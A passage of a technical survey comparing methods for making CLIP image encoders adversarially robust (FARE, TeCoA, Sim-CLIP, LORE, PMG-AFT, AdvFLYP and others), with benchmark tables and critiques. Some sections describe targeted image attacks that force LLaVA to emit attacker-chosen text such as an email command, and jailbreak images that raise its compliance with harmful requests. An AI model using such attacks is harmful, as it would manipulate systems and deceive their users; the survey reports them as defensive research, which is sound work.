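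FARE is less robust than TeCoA when the attack exceeds the training budget. The encoders trained at 2/255 are about equally accurate under attacks of 2/255, but FARE is 6.5 points behind at 4/255. Among the ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 1/255, FARE's accuracy at 4/255 is 2.9% and TeCoA's is 9.6%. This is probably because TeCoA's loss keeps falling as the true caption's score moves further above the others, which leaves some room for a stronger attack. FARE instead reproduces CLIP's narrow margins between captions.

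### Replacing the encoder inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo answer questions about images in free text. Both consist of a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, a language model (Vicuna-7B in LLaVA, MPT-7B in OpenFlamingo) and a trained connection between them. The connection is fitted to the original CLIP's outputs, including their length, so an encoder that produces nearly the same outputs can replace the original without retraining the connection or the language model.

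FARE's loss includes only the class token, an extra vector whose final value serves as CLIP's embedding of the whole image. Both systems read the outputs for all the image patches, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer, so the loss guarantees less for these systems than it seems to. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the tokens in the loss, but this took more memory and computation without improving the results. Preserving the class token evidently preserves much of the other outputs too, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

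They tested captioning with the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100, and question answering with accuracy. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on clean images and under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255:

| Encoder | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.6 / 1.0 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
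| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 57.1 / 23.2 / 15.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 24.1 / 12.1 / 8.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.1 / 29.5 / 17.5 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 27.9 / 19.5 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 61.6 / 31.4 / 22.8 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |

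FARE beats the TeCoA encoder trained with the same perturbation budget on every clean test and on 14 of the 16 tests under attack, with both exceptions on VQAv2. TeCoA's largest relative loss is on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, probably because predicting ImageNet labels doesn't require an encoder to preserve text.

The results with OpenFlamingo are similar on clean images, where the average over the four tests is 53.0 for CLIP, 51.4 for FARE and 46.4 for TeCoA, with FARE and TeCoA both trained at 2/255. Under attacks of 4/255, however, FARE again scores lower than TeCoA (11.9 against 13.3).

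Even the best of these systems is only partly robust. LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 loses 60% of its COCO score under a 4/255 attack.

Such figures are informative only if the attack is strong. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD against each of several correct captions or answers, dropped the images on which the attack had already succeeded, and ran a more precise attack on the rest. On COCO captions at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder scored 30.4 under this attack, compared with 67.9 under an older single attack that took about eight times as long.

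Systems that share the original CLIP encoder also share its vulnerability, even when their language models differ. Adversarial images computed against OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's COCO score to 25.5 when both used the original CLIP. When LLaVA used a FARE encoder instead, the same images had no visible effect (115.9). But an attacker can also download the FARE encoder and attack it directly, and the scores in the table apply to that case.

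### Attacks that force a chosen output

A targeted attack tries to make the model output a text the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack only has to make the answer worse. Schlarmann and colleagues used six target texts, including advice to sell one's stocks, a link to visit and a command to send an email, with 25 images each. They ran 10,000 APGD steps per image and counted an attack as successful only if LLaVA's output contained the exact text.

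| Encoder in LLaVA | Successes at 2/255 | Successes at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 0 | 5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 0 | 3 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 0 | 0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 0 | 0 |

The number of attack steps also matters. With only 500, the attack on the original CLIP at 2/255 succeeded 59% of the time. The difference between three and five successes is too small to rank the two methods, and zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The definition of success is also demanding, and an attacker who only wants LLaVA to misdescribe a photograph has an easier job, as the caption scores show.

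Both methods also helped against jailbreak images, which are designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Using the original CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when shown an unaltered image and 24 when shown one attacked at 16/255. The counts were 13 and 15 with FARE trained at 4/255, and 14 and 14 with TeCoA. Both defences weakened at 64/255, where LLaVA complied with 23 requests using either one and 36 using the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary, since better jailbreak attacks may exist.

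### Supervised against unsupervised

On ImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, TeCoA's clean accuracy is 6 points higher than FARE's, and its robust accuracy at 2/255 is 16 points higher. TeCoA's encoder can discard details that ImageNet's labels don't require, whereas FARE has to keep the entire embedding robust.

That freedom becomes a disadvantage on other tasks. Results on datasets that share ImageNet's classes fall in between. With both models trained at 2/255, FARE had slightly higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on sketches of ImageNet objects (59.7% against 58.4%), but TeCoA's robust accuracy at that budget was 6.9 points higher.

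To see how far each method had moved the embeddings, Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from CLIP's original embedding on 500 ImageNet images:

| Input | CLIP | TeCoA (2/255) | FARE (2/255) | TeCoA (4/255) | FARE (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 236.9 | 32.7 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Images attacked at 4/255 | 903.8 | 301.9 | 103.9 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moved the embeddings of clean images about seven times as far as FARE, in squared distance. This explains why a language model trained on the original embeddings works worse with TeCoA than with FARE. FARE trained at 4/255 moved clean embeddings more than FARE trained at 2/255, but attacks moved its embeddings less.

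An attack only slightly increases TeCoA's distance from the original, from 292.7 to 335.0 for the encoder trained at 4/255. This suggests that TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack but shifted from the original ones. If so, retraining the connection on TeCoA's outputs could recover part of its clean performance in LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could solve the problem of changed embedding lengths, but they kept the connection fixed in every experiment. FARE's lead inside vision-language models has therefore been shown only for encoders that replace the original without further training, which is the case FARE was designed for.

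### Sim-CLIP: cosine similarity between two views

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, argue that squared distance is the wrong measure. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, they write, distances between points become nearly uniform, so an attacked image may look no closer to its clean version than to an unrelated one. They also say that squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. Their loss uses the cosine similarity between the clean embedding R_c and the attacked embedding R_p:

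$$\mathcal{L}=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

The notation sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the embedding in the brackets as a constant.

The arguments against squared distance are weak. FARE applies it to embeddings, not pixels. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a cosine loss differs from it only in ignoring length, which is a disadvantage inside LLaVA. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, the results changed by at most half a point, so the exact measure may not matter much.

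A bigger difference is that both embeddings come from the encoder being trained. The loss includes no frozen copy of CLIP, so it doesn't penalise an encoder whose clean and attacked embeddings drift away from the original together. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would even reach the lowest possible loss. The stop-gradient is meant to prevent this collapse, but it can't in the formula as printed. One term sends a gradient through R_p and the other through R_c, and their sum is exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. Unless the code contains an extra layer that the formula omits, the short training at a low learning rate, starting from CLIP, probably prevents the collapse. The attack formula also uses each image's true label, although Hossain and Imteaj describe the method as unsupervised.

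Hossain and Imteaj trained Sim-CLIP with nearly the same settings as FARE and report better results on most tests. On COCO captions, LLaVA with Sim-CLIP trained at 4/255 scored 122.3 on clean images and 90.3 under attacks of 4/255, compared with 119.4 and 83.5 for FARE. But FARE's 83.5 is about twice the 40.9 it scored under attack in the original tests, which suggests that Hossain and Imteaj used a much weaker attack. For OpenFlamingo with FARE on the same dataset, they report 67.9 at 2/255 and 56.1 at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues got 67.9 and 55.6 with an older attack that they had replaced because it was too weak. Sim-CLIP may still beat FARE on captions under a stronger attack, but we can't tell from these numbers.

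The classification figures for FARE agree much better with the original ones. In classification, Sim-CLIP leads FARE at 4/255 by an average of half a point over six datasets, and FARE is ahead on two of them. In the targeted attacks, Sim-CLIP trained at 2/255 failed once in 100 attempts and FARE failed three times.

### LORE: a limit on how far clean embeddings may move

Khodabandeh and colleagues keep FARE's loss and its frozen target. Their complaint is that FARE damages clean accuracy, especially early in training and with large budgets. Because FARE has only one term, a strong attack can pull the encoder far from the original before it has learned any robustness. LORE adds a limit on the movement of each clean embedding:

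$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

A smaller ρ keeps the encoder closer to CLIP but leaves less room for robustness. With ρ = 0.1, a common setting in the experiments, an embedding may move by up to 32% of its length. By the argument used for FARE, its similarity to any caption can then change by at most 2√ρ, or 0.63, which is again far too loose a bound to guarantee that a prediction stays the same.

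Training can't enforce such a limit directly, so LORE turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ(x) for each image. A small network computes λ(x) from the image's original embedding. For each batch, LORE runs the attack once, updates the encoder five times, and then updates the small network once, raising λ where an embedding has moved too far and lowering it where the embedding is within the limit. When Khodabandeh and colleagues tried several fixed weights instead, the resulting encoders had lower robust accuracy than LORE's at similar clean accuracy.

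In their tests on ViT-B/32, LORE beat FARE at every training budget, and by more at larger ones. But the FARE encoders in this comparison are weaker than those that Schlarmann and colleagues trained. Both groups averaged over the same 13 datasets, used the same two attacks, and measured almost the same clean accuracy for the original CLIP (64.0% and 64.1%), so their results should be roughly comparable:

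| Training budget | Method | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | FARE, baseline in the LORE study | 60.0 | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| 1/255 | FARE, original recipe | 60.5 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| 4/255 | FARE, baseline in the LORE study | 44.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |
| 4/255 | FARE, original recipe | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |

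LORE's advantage disappears at 1/255 when it is compared with the original recipe. At 4/255, its advantage shrinks from 5.5 to 1.6 points in clean accuracy and from 4.3 to 0.6 points in robust accuracy.

The number of weight updates probably explains this. The original recipe uses batches of 128 images, or about 10,000 updates per epoch. Khodabandeh and colleagues used batches of at least 448, which gives FARE fewer than 3,000 updates per epoch. LORE makes five updates per batch, or up to 14,000 per epoch, and they found that it improves with more updates per batch. Because of the extra updates, LORE needs about 20 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with FARE's 11, but they report that it often reaches a given robust accuracy in less time.

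The case for LORE is stronger at large budgets. After training at 10/255, average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets is 28.0% with FARE and 41.2% with LORE. There are no results for the original FARE recipe at that budget, so the true gap may be smaller, but batch size probably doesn't explain all 13 points. LORE also worked on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. After training at 8/255, the ViT-B version had 80.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet with LORE and 69.4% with FARE. Khodabandeh and colleagues didn't compare LORE with the simpler remedy of raising ε gradually, which also protects the early epochs.

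### Inherited faults

FARE trains an encoder to copy CLIP, so when CLIP misclassifies a clean photograph, the encoder learns to give the same wrong answer under attack. On clean ImageNet images, FARE at 2/255 ended just below CLIP in accuracy, while TeCoA, which trains on the labels, gained about five points. Copying CLIP also limits robust accuracy. CLIP identifies the aircraft variant in only 31.8% of images, so an encoder that copied it perfectly under every attack would have a robust accuracy of 31.8% on that dataset. The copy isn't exact, and FARE's accuracy on the everyday objects of Caltech rose by 1.5 points, but the loss isn't designed to produce such gains.

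For a single task with labelled images, this is a good reason to prefer a supervised loss. The objection is weaker when the encoder has to serve many tasks, because TeCoA corrected CLIP's errors on ImageNet but added new ones elsewhere. Schlarmann and colleagues used a benchmark of yes-or-no questions to test whether LLaVA reports objects that aren't in the picture. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed objects, was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, with the latter two trained at 2/255. On science questions with images, the same encoders gave accuracies of 64.5%, 63.4% and 61.1%. FARE inherited whatever faults CLIP had here and made them slightly worse, but the supervised TeCoA encoder was worse still.

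Correcting the faults would also conflict with the reason for using FARE in a vision-language model, because it would change the embeddings, and the connection to the language model was trained only on the old ones. One way around this would be to correct the encoder with ordinary training, retrain the connection once, and then use the corrected encoder as FARE's frozen target. The DINOv2 experiments suggest that the loss works with any target, but the quality of the result depends on the target. Khodabandeh and colleagues list this dependence on a good pretrained model among LORE's limitations, and a tighter limit on drift makes it stronger.

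## Keeping CLIP's accuracy on other datasets

FARE limits forgetting by training the fine-tuned encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings. Other methods keep a loss based on labels or captions and preserve CLIP's accuracy on other datasets with extra penalties or different training data.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The most direct measure is clean accuracy on datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning, compared with the original CLIP's accuracy on the same datasets. Researchers also measure how far the weights have moved relative to their original size:

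$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_2}$$

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for CLIP's original ones.

Wang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA on TinyImageNet moves CLIP's weights further than fine-tuning on clean images does. They attribute this to attacked images being far from the ordinary images CLIP learned from, so the network has to change more to classify them. Clean accuracy, averaged over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets, was 60.0% for the original CLIP, 54.8% after clean fine-tuning and 47.0% after TeCoA.

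Weight distance is a poor way to compare different methods, though. Wang and colleagues also trained TeCoA as a visual prompt, which leaves every pretrained weight unchanged, so the distance is zero. Clean accuracy still fell to 28.5%, far below its level after full fine-tuning. A prompt can evidently disturb CLIP's outputs more than fine-tuning the weights does.

### PMG-AFT: the original CLIP as a guide

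Wang and colleagues' own method, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds two terms to the TeCoA loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(p_{adv},y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{adv}\,\|\,p_{orig})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{adv}\,\|\,p_{clean})$$

Each p is a probability distribution over the training classes. The new encoder produces p_adv from the attacked image and p_clean from the clean one, while a frozen copy of CLIP produces p_orig from the attacked image. The last term is the TRADES penalty with its two arguments swapped. The weights α and β are both 1.

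Suppose the new encoder gives an attacked photograph of a dog the probabilities 98% dog, 1% wolf and 1% truck, while the frozen CLIP gives 60%, 39% and 1%. The classification loss is only 0.02, so training on the label alone would barely change the encoder. The KL divergence from CLIP's probabilities is 0.44, and reducing it raises the probability of wolf again. Guidance from the frozen CLIP therefore preserves similarities between classes that the labels don't capture.

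The frozen CLIP is not always a good guide, because it receives the attacked image. Its encoder and the one being fine-tuned are identical at the start of training, so an attack that fools one fools both, and the frozen CLIP then favours the wrong class.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet for ten epochs with a budget of 1/255 and tested at the same budget. These are the averages over all 16 datasets, in %:

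| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.98 | 17.38 | 1.74 | none |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 54.76 | 13.79 | not reported | 234 |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | 10.33 | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71 | 31.95 | 17.91 | 849 |

Leaving out TinyImageNet slightly increases PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA, to 9.4 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 points in accuracy under PGD. TeCoA is more robust on TinyImageNet, as one would expect from a method that fits the training labels more closely.

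The results for single datasets are less dependable. For pet breeds and aircraft, nearly every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the tests used only a few hundred images per dataset. With 256 images, the standard error is up to about three points. Undefended CLIP also kept 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, so that attack was weak and the AutoAttack column is better evidence.

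Adding only the guide to TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy from 27.0% to 28.4%. Then adding the third, TRADES-like term raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. The guide provides most of the protection against forgetting, and the third term provides most of the extra robustness.

When Wang and colleagues compared image features by ℓ2 distance instead of comparing probabilities, clean accuracy fell to 38.3% and robust accuracy to 22.9%, both lower than TeCoA's without a guide. This is surprising because FARE's entire loss is a distance between embeddings. The likely reason for the difference is that FARE's target is CLIP's embedding of the clean image, while PMG-AFT's target comes from the attacked image, whose embedding the attack may have moved a long way.

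### AdvFLYP: attacked web images with their own captions

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes CLIP's loss of accuracy on other datasets to the data and objective used in fine-tuning. CLIP was pretrained on a wide range of web images, each with its own caption. TeCoA and PMG-AFT instead fine-tune it on ImageNet, a curated dataset, and match more than a thousand photographs per class to a single caption such as "a photo of a dog".

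One test of the diagnosis was to fine-tune CLIP on 100,000 images without any attacks. With captioned web images, average accuracy on 14 datasets was 62.1%, compared with 62.0% for the original CLIP. With labelled ImageNet images, it fell to 60.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. That drop fits the diagnosis, but it is only 1.5 points. TeCoA, which was trained with attacks on all of ImageNet, lost 10.7 points on the same 14 datasets, so the attacks probably cause most of the forgetting.

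Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. It uses a million image-caption pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. Each step takes 256 pairs and applies CLIP's original contrastive loss, which matches images to captions within the batch. The attack perturbs all 256 images jointly, because making one image more similar to another image's caption raises the loss for both pairs. AdvFLYP trains only the image encoder. When Xing and colleagues also trained the text encoder, clean and robust accuracy both fell.

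The full version adds two optional penalties. Each compares the new encoder's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image and with the original CLIP's output on the attacked image. The logit penalty compares probabilities over the captions in the batch, much as PMG-AFT compares probabilities over classes. The feature penalty compares the embeddings, scaled to length 1.

The baselines in this table trained on ImageNet. All the encoders are ViT-B/32 and trained at 1/255, and the accuracies (in %) are averages over the 14 datasets:

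| Encoder | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 20.97 | 3.42 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 16.57 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 | 17.00 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27 | 34.94 | 19.01 |
| AdvFLYP, logit penalty | 53.86 | 37.40 | not reported |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty | 57.50 | 35.01 | not reported |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 | 20.35 |

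The logit penalty adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy and slightly lowers clean accuracy. The feature penalty adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. When added to TeCoA, the logit penalty improves both accuracies, by 1.7 points robust and 2.9 points clean, and the feature penalty adds about one point to each. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web pairs distort the embeddings more than attacks on ImageNet classes do, so the feature penalty has more to correct. They measured an average angle between clean and attacked embeddings of about 34° for CLIP, 7° for plain AdvFLYP and 6° with both penalties. But they give no angle for TeCoA, so these measurements don't test that explanation.

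Two further experiments help separate the effect of the objective from that of the images. Applying the contrastive loss to ImageNet with the usual class captions gave 31.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below TeCoA, so the loss alone doesn't help. Xing and colleagues then had a vision-language model write a separate description of every ImageNet image, and trained on those with both penalties. This gave 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for AdvFLYP on web data. Most of AdvFLYP's gain over PMG-AFT therefore seems to come from giving each image its own caption, and less than a point from using web images.

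The web images help on subjects that ImageNet covers thinly. Robust accuracy on cars was 24.6% with web images and 19.3% with captioned ImageNet, and the gap was similar for scenes. Captioned ImageNet did better on pets (65.0% against 59.9%) and on the everyday objects of STL-10.

AdvFLYP also needs a lot of data. With 100,000 pairs, the full version reached only 31.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 53.7% clean accuracy, and both rose steadily with more pairs. It also lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 52.4%, compared with 61.7% for PMG-AFT.

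### Text-guided attention

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) constrains which parts of an image resemble its caption. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 7 × 7 patches. The method computes the dot product of each patch's feature vector with the embedding of the true class's caption, which gives 49 numbers. It then enlarges this grid to the size of the image and normalizes it to get an attention map A(x). Yu and colleagues observed that on attacked images the map often shifts to the background or to another object. This shift may be a by-product of the attack, which works by lowering the image's similarity to the true caption, rather than the cause of the error.

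The training loss keeps the map where the original CLIP puts it on the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}+\alpha\,\|A(x')-A_0(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2$$

A₀ is the frozen CLIP's map, and x′ is the attacked image. Unlike PMG-AFT's guide, the target always comes from a clean image.

After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet at 1/255, the method reached 56.4% clean accuracy and 42.1% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, averaged over the same 16 datasets that Wang and colleagues used. PMG-AFT reached 46.6% and 32.5% in Yu and colleagues' runs. Most of the gain came from the β term, which involves no attacked images and raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 42.0%.

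There are strong reasons to doubt the robust figure. Raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 reduced robust accuracy from 42.0% to 32.3%, and lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 reduced it to 31.6%. In a similar test on held-out TinyImageNet images, clean accuracy varied by at most two points and robust accuracy by up to 18. Such jumps can mean that PGD is failing to find attacks that exist. For the AutoAttack test, Yu and colleagues trained an encoder with β at 0.009 instead of 0.05. It scored 30.9%, 0.08 points above PMG-AFT.

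When Xing and colleagues ran the released code on ImageNet, accuracy was 37.9% under ten-step PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. At 2/255, accuracy was only 9.3% even under PGD, half of PMG-AFT's 18.7%. The method stayed robust under AutoAttack in other runs on TinyImageNet, but its PGD results need to be checked with AutoAttack on the same encoder before anyone relies on them.

### Semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning

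Zhang and colleagues' semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT) changes the captions, because attacks that lower an image's similarity to "a photo of a dog" often leave its similarity to richer descriptions of a dog intact. Sparse adversarial fine-tuning, an unrelated method, is also abbreviated SAFT.

Before training, a language model writes several descriptions of what each class looks like. The method embeds them with CLIP's text encoder and keeps the five most similar to the embedding of the class name, which is meant to remove invented details. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity to these five descriptions, and the weight update raises it again. Zhang and colleagues also use the text-guided attention loss, so their gains are in addition to that method's. In a variant, a multimodal model writes the descriptions after seeing five example images per class.

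On TinyImageNet at 1/255, with averages over the 15 other datasets, the results were as follows (in %):

| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 26.69 |
| Text-guided attention | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| Semantic-aware, language model | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |
| Semantic-aware, multimodal model | 56.01 | 33.78 | not reported |

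The lead over text-guided attention shrinks from 3.85 points under PGD to 1.17 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead is about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs, which is 1.04 points under PGD.

The results also depend too much on using five descriptions. On TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, average robust accuracy was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. Text-guided attention alone, the method Zhang and colleagues built on, averages 47.1% on these datasets, and five of the ten settings they tried did worse. They chose five descriptions using datasets that also count towards the final average. If more descriptions generally made attacks stronger, robust accuracy should rise more smoothly.

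After one epoch on ImageNet, PMG-AFT was the most robust under PGD (32.8%), ahead of the multimodal variant (31.7%). The variant had much higher clean accuracy, 63.7% against 55.0%, and even beat CLIP fine-tuned on clean images (62.5%). That would be an excellent trade, but the test didn't include AutoAttack, and the robustness from the attention loss collapsed under AutoAttack when Xing and colleagues used that loss on ImageNet. The results for the larger ViT-L/14 are unusable because clean and robust accuracy are identical to two decimals on three datasets.

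The method used 38.8 GB of memory and 1,098 seconds per epoch, compared with 21.3 GB and 786 seconds for text-guided attention.

### What each remedy constrains

Methods that constrain the weights, such as penalizing weight changes or averaging the new weights with the original ones, don't control which outputs change. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, averaging gave lower clean and robust accuracy than PMG-AFT, which constrains outputs directly. PMG-AFT's constraint covers only the training classes, so training on TinyImageNet leaves CLIP's behaviour on other captions fairly unconstrained. FARE constrains the whole embedding, which protects CLIP's behaviour on every caption. Text-guided attention constrains each patch only along the direction of the true caption.

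AdvFLYP trains on a million varied captions, which constrain the encoder's embedding in far more directions than 200 class names do. Semantic-aware fine-tuning adds more text per class but no new classes. Proxy transfer, a distillation method, instead divides training into two stages.

The published numbers don't support a ranking of these approaches, even though the studies all use ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255. Four groups have tested TeCoA and PMG-AFT side by side (clean / PGD accuracy, in %):

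| Study | Fine-tuning dataset | PGD steps in test | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 10 | 47.0 / 27.0 | 55.7 / 32.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 100 | 45.8 / 28.1 | 46.6 / 32.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 100 | 43.1 / 26.0 | 37.4 / 27.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, one epoch | 100 | 53.6 / 31.3 | 55.0 / 32.8 |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 10 | 51.4 / 33.8 | 54.3 / 35.9 |

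PMG-AFT is more robust than TeCoA in all five comparisons, by 1.5 to 5 points. Its effect on clean accuracy ranges from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 5.7, so whether it reduces forgetting, its main claimed benefit, depends on who trained it. Fine-tuning on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet raised TeCoA's clean accuracy by ten points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, more than most of the remedies add.

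The FARE baselines are also weak. Xing and colleagues' FARE encoder scored 3.4% under AutoAttack at 2/255. The ViT-B/32 that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at the same budget of 1/255, but with ten attack steps, scored 20.1% at 2/255 with 60.5% clean accuracy. AdvFLYP's best version scored 20.4% with 55.8% clean accuracy. The two groups used different test datasets and slightly different attacks, so these results don't show that FARE is better, but they remove most of the evidence that AdvFLYP is more robust at that budget.

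## Distilling robustness from a teacher that was never made robust

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. PMG-AFT and FARE use a form of distillation, because both compare the encoder in training with a frozen copy of the original CLIP. Most work on distilling robustness uses a separate, adversarially trained teacher. Adversarial training takes K + 1 times the computation of standard training, which is prohibitive for a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, so several groups have tried teachers trained without it.

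### Distillation on clean images

The first results were discouraging. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary distillation loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x),\,T^t(x)\big)$$

where S and T are the class probabilities of the student and the teacher. The temperature t, which was 30 here, divides both networks' scores before the conversion to probabilities, so that classes other than the top one get a visible share. The loss uses only clean images and no true labels. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, in %:

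| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.75 / 0.0 | ResNet-18 | 94.92 / 0.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.75 / 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.54 / 44.46 | ResNet-18 | 76.13 / 40.13 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 76.54 / 44.46 | MobileNetV2 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| Robust WideResNet, classic loss | 84.41 / 45.75 | MobileNetV2 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
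| Robust WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | MobileNetV2 | 85.6 / 21.69 |

The students of the standard teacher have no robustness. The loss constrains their outputs only at the clean images, so those outputs can change sharply a few pixel levels away. The students of the robust ResNet-18 acquired most of its robustness even though they never trained on an attacked image. This is probably because a robust network's scores on clean images depend on features that small perturbations can't easily change, and a student can match those scores closely only by using similar features.

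The two WideResNets are much larger than the ResNet-18 and at least as robust, but they were worse teachers. The first one's student reached 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points more than its teacher, probably because the teacher's outputs on the training images were nearly the same as the true labels, which turned distillation into ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%.

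### Distillation on attacked images

Goldblum and colleagues then put the attack into the loss. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARD}}=\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x'),\,T^t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big)$$

where x′ is the image after a ten-step PGD attack on the student. The student has to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. With α at 1, the usual setting, the second term disappears. Training takes as long as ordinary adversarial training (about 41 hours, against 5 for distillation on clean images). The teacher adds almost nothing to that, because its outputs on the clean images don't change and a program can compute them once and store them.

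These are the results for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10, under the same test:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Classic adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59 | 44.79 |
| ARD, standard ResNet-18 as teacher | 84.18 | 44.61 |
| ARD, standard WideResNet as teacher | 84.43 | 42.51 |
| ARD, robust ResNet-18 as teacher | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| ARD, robust WideResNet as teacher | 82.63 | 50.42 |

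With a standard ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student's robust accuracy is 0.0% after distillation on clean images and 44.61% after ARD. The robustness comes from the student's own adversarial training, and the teacher only supplies labels. TRADES gives almost the same result, which makes sense because the two losses are so similar. TRADES ties a network's prediction on the attacked image to its own prediction on the clean image, while ARD ties it to another network's. A robust teacher adds about six points of robust accuracy, so the teacher's robustness matters here, but much less than the student's training on attacked images.

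### One standard CLIP as the teacher of another

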